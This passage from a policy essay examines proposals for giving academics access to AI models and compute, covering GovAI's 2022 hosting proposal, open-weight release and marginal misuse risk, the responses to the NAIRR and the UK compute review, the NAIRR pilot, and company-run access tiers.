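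The premise about withholding weights fits the leading American companies better than their competitors. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that giving the weights away could still make business sense because other firms could host K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone. A company with the best model can charge for exclusive access, but one a few months behind may gain more from wide adoption.

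American companies also release some models openly and keep others closed. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, the same month as its closed GPT-5. The open model scores about nine points lower on Epoch AI's index of general ability, slightly more than the average gap between the best open and closed models in 2026.

Large models are hard to run even when their weights are free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At one byte per parameter, they would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $640,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues give. Compressing the model would reduce the cost, but few university groups could afford even half. A public fund could help by hosting such models. It would have little reason to restrict which parts researchers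 may examine, since anyone can already download them.

### Whether open release adds to misuse

GovAI's 2022 proposal also favoured APIs because they make misuse harder. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, object that such arguments often overlook marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to that from existing technology. For example, an open model may help someone plan a cyberattack, but only slightly more than the tools they already had. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to estimate the marginal risk, and in some cases they thought it was low. They also accept that open models are hard to monitor.

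Stanford researchers drew policy conclusions from this work in a 2025 submission to the US government, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. They argued that open models let scientists reproduce results, adapt models and look for dangers. They also argued that broad restrictions would hold back American developers without stopping China, and would leave the world more dependent on Chinese models. They preferred targeted safeguards and legal protection for outsiders who test companies' systems in good faith. Anderljung and colleagues could accept most of this, since they never asked for a ban on open release.

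The best argument for hosting is that a developer can still publish the weights later if the risks turn out to be small, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. This is a reason to wait when nobody can estimate the marginal risk, though a weaker one if equally capable weights are already public, because keeping one more model private then adds little protection.

Newer models have also made the possible harm more concrete. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI warns that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The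 Firefox result means that low estimates of marginal risk from 2024, when models were far weaker, are no longer reliable. It does not measure marginal risk itself, because a skilled attacker might manage the same thing with other tools.

Most models that academics train with public compute would add little to this danger. When Besiroglu and colleagues wrote, the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data, as language models do) from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained with less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model. Someone who wanted to produce propaganda would do better to download a more capable model, such as Kimi. But ProtT5-XXL was trained on proteins, and a specialised biology model might do something dangerous that larger general models cannot. A compute fund would have a stronger case for keeping the weights of such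 a model private than for restricting access to a university's chatbot.

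## How the proposal was received and what public programmes did

When the Task Force issued its interim report in May 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation asked the public how to put the plan into practice. Their *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) drew 24 responses by the end of June. Heim and Anderljung submitted one that restated the April post. Other respondents saw some of the same problems but mostly wanted different solutions.

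### The responses of June 2022

Anthropic's response cited the post's estimate that a study of bias in GPT-3 cost less than $100. The company argued that testing existing models is a cheap way to involve academics from many disciplines, and that at this price the NAIRR could support thousands of them. It wanted the NAIRR to catalogue testbeds, the datasets and software used to evaluate AI systems, and to pay for new ones where it found gaps. The post had proposed a platform because researchers can run such tests only on models they can access, but Anthropic's recommendations do not include one.

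Anthropic observed that companies developed nearly all compute-intensive models and tightly controlled access to them, so it proposed helping academics build their own. It asked the Task Force to set aside around 30% of the NAIRR's capacity for a few projects that would build and study systems as large as the companies' models. It had in mind a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, costing roughly $4 billion over three years. For comparison, it noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had spent over $124 billion on capital investment in 2021 alone.

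On those figures, the 30% would cost about $1.2 billion, more than 100 times what the post had estimated for every AI doctoral student in the country to run five bias studies. It would also fund a different kind of research. Academics who train their own model can choose the data, keep every intermediate version and publish all of it, but their findings may not carry over to a commercial model trained in another way.

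IBM's response came closer to what the post proposed. It named "data and models" as one of four core components of the NAIRR, and the models were pretrained ones from across AI science. The list does not specify whether researchers would download these models or send requests to a host.

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and datasets, favoured open science with some exceptions in its response. It asked the NAIRR to monitor or restrict datasets and models whose creators intended harm, or in which harmful content was overrepresented. It also asked for legal experts to write licences that would let the NAIRR act against people who misused its resources. These restrictions might never apply to a language model that a university trained on ordinary text with good intentions, even though the GovAI authors expected propagandists to exploit this kind of model.

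Pretrained models were one of several resources that companies had, academics lacked and the Task Force could add to its list. Yonadav Shavit and four other academics thought the interim report had left out another important one, paid human workers. Companies were already using large numbers of people to rate AI outputs and demonstrate good behaviour, which Shavit's group considered essential to making AI safe. University teams could not negotiate bulk rates and had no staff to manage the workers, so the group asked the NAIRR to buy this labour centrally and to deal only with firms that met ethical standards.

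The recommendation Heim and Anderljung added in June, that projects with more compute receive more review, had wider support. Anthropic wanted large projects to undergo an enhanced review of their possible social effects. Stanford HAI proposed giving everyone a basic allowance and requiring an ethics statement from those who wanted more. It did so partly because reviewing every request by hand would be onerous and early-stage projects give reviewers little to examine.

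In their response, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and two colleagues recommended that the NAIRR use "compute accounting", a standard method of recording how many arithmetic operations each project uses. The NAIRR would ask little of small projects and audit the largest, which the four considered the riskiest. GovAI's tiers would need a similar measure of compute use.

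### The Task Force's final plan

The NAIRR Task Force's final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, was published in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. It proposes a "commons" where researchers would share and document their data, code and models, and other users would help curate them. Contributors might earn public recognition or preferential access to the NAIRR's resources. Users could download models from a repository without using any of their credits. The plan does not propose an API for hosted pretrained models, which was the centre of the GovAI proposal.

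The plan is vaguer on whether research budgets would cover a company's API fees. Researchers would receive credits redeemable for computer time, data access "or other services", and the last category could include API fees. But the Task Force intended to base its rates on the cost of computing time and storage, and did not discuss paying for requests to someone else's model. The plan would have allowed the NAIRR's operator to adopt GovAI's recommendation but did not require it.

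The NAIRR most closely matches GovAI's proposal in its incentives for companies. A company could compete for funding as a resource provider, or it could contribute tools, data, models or computing power in exchange for access to the NAIRR. A smaller developer short of compute might accept that exchange. The NAIRR Task Force thought partners might also value contact with potential recruits and the chance to learn from research that used their contributions. GovAI had likewise hoped that companies would want to hear about flaws in their models.

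#### Controlled access to data, open access to products

The Task Force designed a system of controlled access for data rather than models. It divided the NAIRR into an open zone and a secure zone, with the secure zone intended for material such as health records and confidential government statistics. The secure zone would follow a framework called the Five Safes. Under this framework, reviewers approve each project and the people working on it. Users complete training, sign security agreements and work on a central platform that monitors them. The data has safeguards against re-identification, and staff check what users take out.

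This closely resembles structured access, because researchers can work with something valuable without taking a copy. The same enclave could have held the weights of a risky model. The Task Force may have thought of data first because statutes already restricted who could see medical and statistical records, and the secure zone had to comply with them. Language model weights had no comparable legal protection.

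The Task Force wanted researchers to share what they produced openly. It recommended that the NAIRR's operator and resource providers adopt "the principle of open source for products developed with Federal funds", with exceptions for some small businesses and for protected data. It also recommended that research products in general be free to all once they were mature and well documented. The plan has no exception for models that could do harm. GovAI's authors had such models in mind when they proposed hosting as a safer way for academics to share their work. The principle's scope is also unclear. The examples in that part of the plan are software and tools, and the draft law at the back only encourages openness, so an operator might have decided that the principle didn't cover model weights.

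#### Training large models

The final plan is closer to Anthropic's response than to GovAI's on closed models. The Task Force wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. At full capacity, the NAIRR would serve 75,000 ordinary users and up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3.

The planned capacity was 140 to 180 million hours on machines with four GPUs each. If that is an annual figure, as the number of teams per year implies, it equals about 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously. Anthropic had asked for 100,000, a similar number of chips, though the chips might have differed greatly in power. A public programme would find it hard to catch up by building capacity, as the choice of GPT-3 as a benchmark shows. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Even if the NAIRR had reached full capacity on schedule, about two years after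 the programme's launch, its users would have been training models of a size that companies had reached more than four years earlier.

#### Review by size of request

The NAIRR Task Force also adopted the principle that larger requests should face more review. For about $1,000 worth of computing, an applicant would fill in a simple form and get an answer from staff within two weeks. Larger requests would go to panels that met every quarter, and applicants would have to describe the work, their funding and the computing they needed. These questions are about scientific merit and efficient use. The draft law addresses the danger of a project by calling for reviews and audits of the safety and trustworthiness of systems built with the NAIRR. It also calls for closer scrutiny of applications according to the "value or type" of the resources requested. GovAI's proposal had recommended both kinds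 of test.

It is unclear whether GovAI's proposal led to these provisions. The Task Force lists GovAI among the organisations that responded to its interim report, and says it reviewed the responses. But Stanford, Anthropic and Sheehan's group had asked for much the same thing in the same month, and the Task Force had held a session on ethical review of NAIRR projects on 8 April 2022, three days before the GovAI post appeared. The origin of the draft law is also unclear. Anthropic and a software trade association had both suggested including one, and the Task Force may have followed their advice or planned to write one anyway.

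### The British version

Heim and Anderljung submitted the proposal to the British government's Future of Compute Review in August 2022, in response to its call for evidence. They recommended that any British compute fund be able to host models behind an API, whether the models came from its own users, companies, other academics or the government. They suggested that outsiders use this access to examine systems that affect the public, such as one that identifies suspected tax fraud. They also wondered whether social media companies could give researchers similar access to their recommendation algorithms, to test whether the algorithms increase political polarisation.

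In their evidence to the British review, Heim and Anderljung raised a more basic question than the American post did. They urged the review to consider how best to support academic AI research, without assuming that the answer was compute. Researchers given money could spend it on staff, data or computing, and might choose better than a central planner. But a national fund could negotiate lower prices, and university purchasing rules can make it hard for a research group to buy computing time. Heim and Anderljung left the question open. They also pointed out that academics need help with running models as well as training them. BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a machine that could hold it cost over $199,000 at launch.

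They also gave an example of a control that hosting makes possible. The host of a drug discovery model could block any result with predicted toxicity above a set level.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, sent the review a separate submission with authors from Cambridge and Anthropic. The review's 2023 report recommended a UK AI Research Resource to narrow the gap between universities and companies. It discussed the risks of compute-intensive AI in a short paragraph and made no practical recommendations about them.

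Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity. They wanted the government to consider requiring companies to report very large training runs, and cloud providers to check who their biggest AI customers were. They recommended that the new research resource offer tiered access to compute and, citing the GovAI post, "API access to frontier models". For details, they referred readers to CLTR's evidence on tiered access and the reporting of training runs, and to GovAI's post and evidence on model access.

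Whittlestone and colleagues' argument for model access is simpler than the one in the 2022 post. One reason to give academics a national computer is to let them scrutinise the most advanced models and hold their developers to account. Whittlestone and colleagues thought the government could achieve this more directly by getting academics access to models that companies had already built. The 2022 post had recommended starting with models from universities because those would be easiest to obtain. By 2023, ChatGPT was famous and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved alarmingly in public, so the models people most wanted to examine belonged to companies.

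Heim and Anderljung co-wrote both the proposal and this response, so the British citation is partly self-citation. The other three co-authors of the response worked at CLTR, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and at OpenAI. Their support shows that the idea had spread beyond GovAI, though within a fairly small circle of people who worked on compute and AI risk. The OpenAI employee's signature did not commit the company to providing anything.

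Britain built its AI Research Resource around two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Researchers can use them to train models or run ones they have downloaded.

### The NAIRR pilot and operations centre

The Task Force had suggested that a small pilot could start on existing machines while the government set up the full NAIRR. The National Science Foundation launched one in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. Much of what the partners offered was computing power, but some was access to closed models.

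OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. It offered up to $250,000 more in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minority students. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to Claude through its API for projects related to climate change. Microsoft's contribution of cloud computing included access to the OpenAI models it sold through its own service.

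These offers put part of the 2022 proposal into practice. A public programme helped academics use closed models, and companies contributed access voluntarily, as the GovAI authors had hoped some would. But the researchers used each company's ordinary commercial service, whereas the authors had wanted a common platform with deeper access to the models. The National Deep Inference Fabric comes closer to that, but only for open-weight models.

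The amounts offered were modest, and researchers may have used less. OpenAI's $1 million would pay for 10,000 simple bias studies at the post's price of $100 each, or only 25 repeats of the $40,000 comparison of AI agents that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran in 2025.

The companies also decided what the access was for. OpenAI's main offer supported the kind of scrutiny that GovAI's authors wanted. Anthropic's was for people using Claude as a tool in other work, so researchers could not have used it to study bias in Claude itself. A shared platform with its own rules could have let researchers choose their own questions, if the companies had agreed to join.

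In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for the NAIRR, under the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin. Each university had supplied a member of the Task Force. The centre resembles the "Operating Entity" in the 2023 plan, an organisation outside government that would run the NAIRR from day to day, bring in resource providers and write the access policies. The Task Force had expected such a body to be in place within a year of its report, and a first working version of the NAIRR within 21 months. The centre was announced more than three and a half years after the report.

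The delay matters for model access because the pilot depended on what each partner chose to give, while a permanent operator can negotiate with companies for all its users.

### Access run by companies

Meanwhile, developers have built their own access tiers. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

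The GovAI post had recommended much the same division, but Anthropic could have arrived at it without the post. OpenAI was vetting uses of GPT-3 before the post appeared, and any company that sells a model with dangerous uses has its own reasons to screen customers.

The main difference is who decides on access. Under the 2022 proposal, a public body would have run the platform and assessed applications, at least for models on its own servers. Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos, and offers it to organisations that need its abilities for their own work. Someone repeating the study of anti-Muslim bias would not need Mythos, because Fable's safeguards concern other subjects. But an academic who wanted to check how much the unrestricted model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to ask Anthropic for permission.
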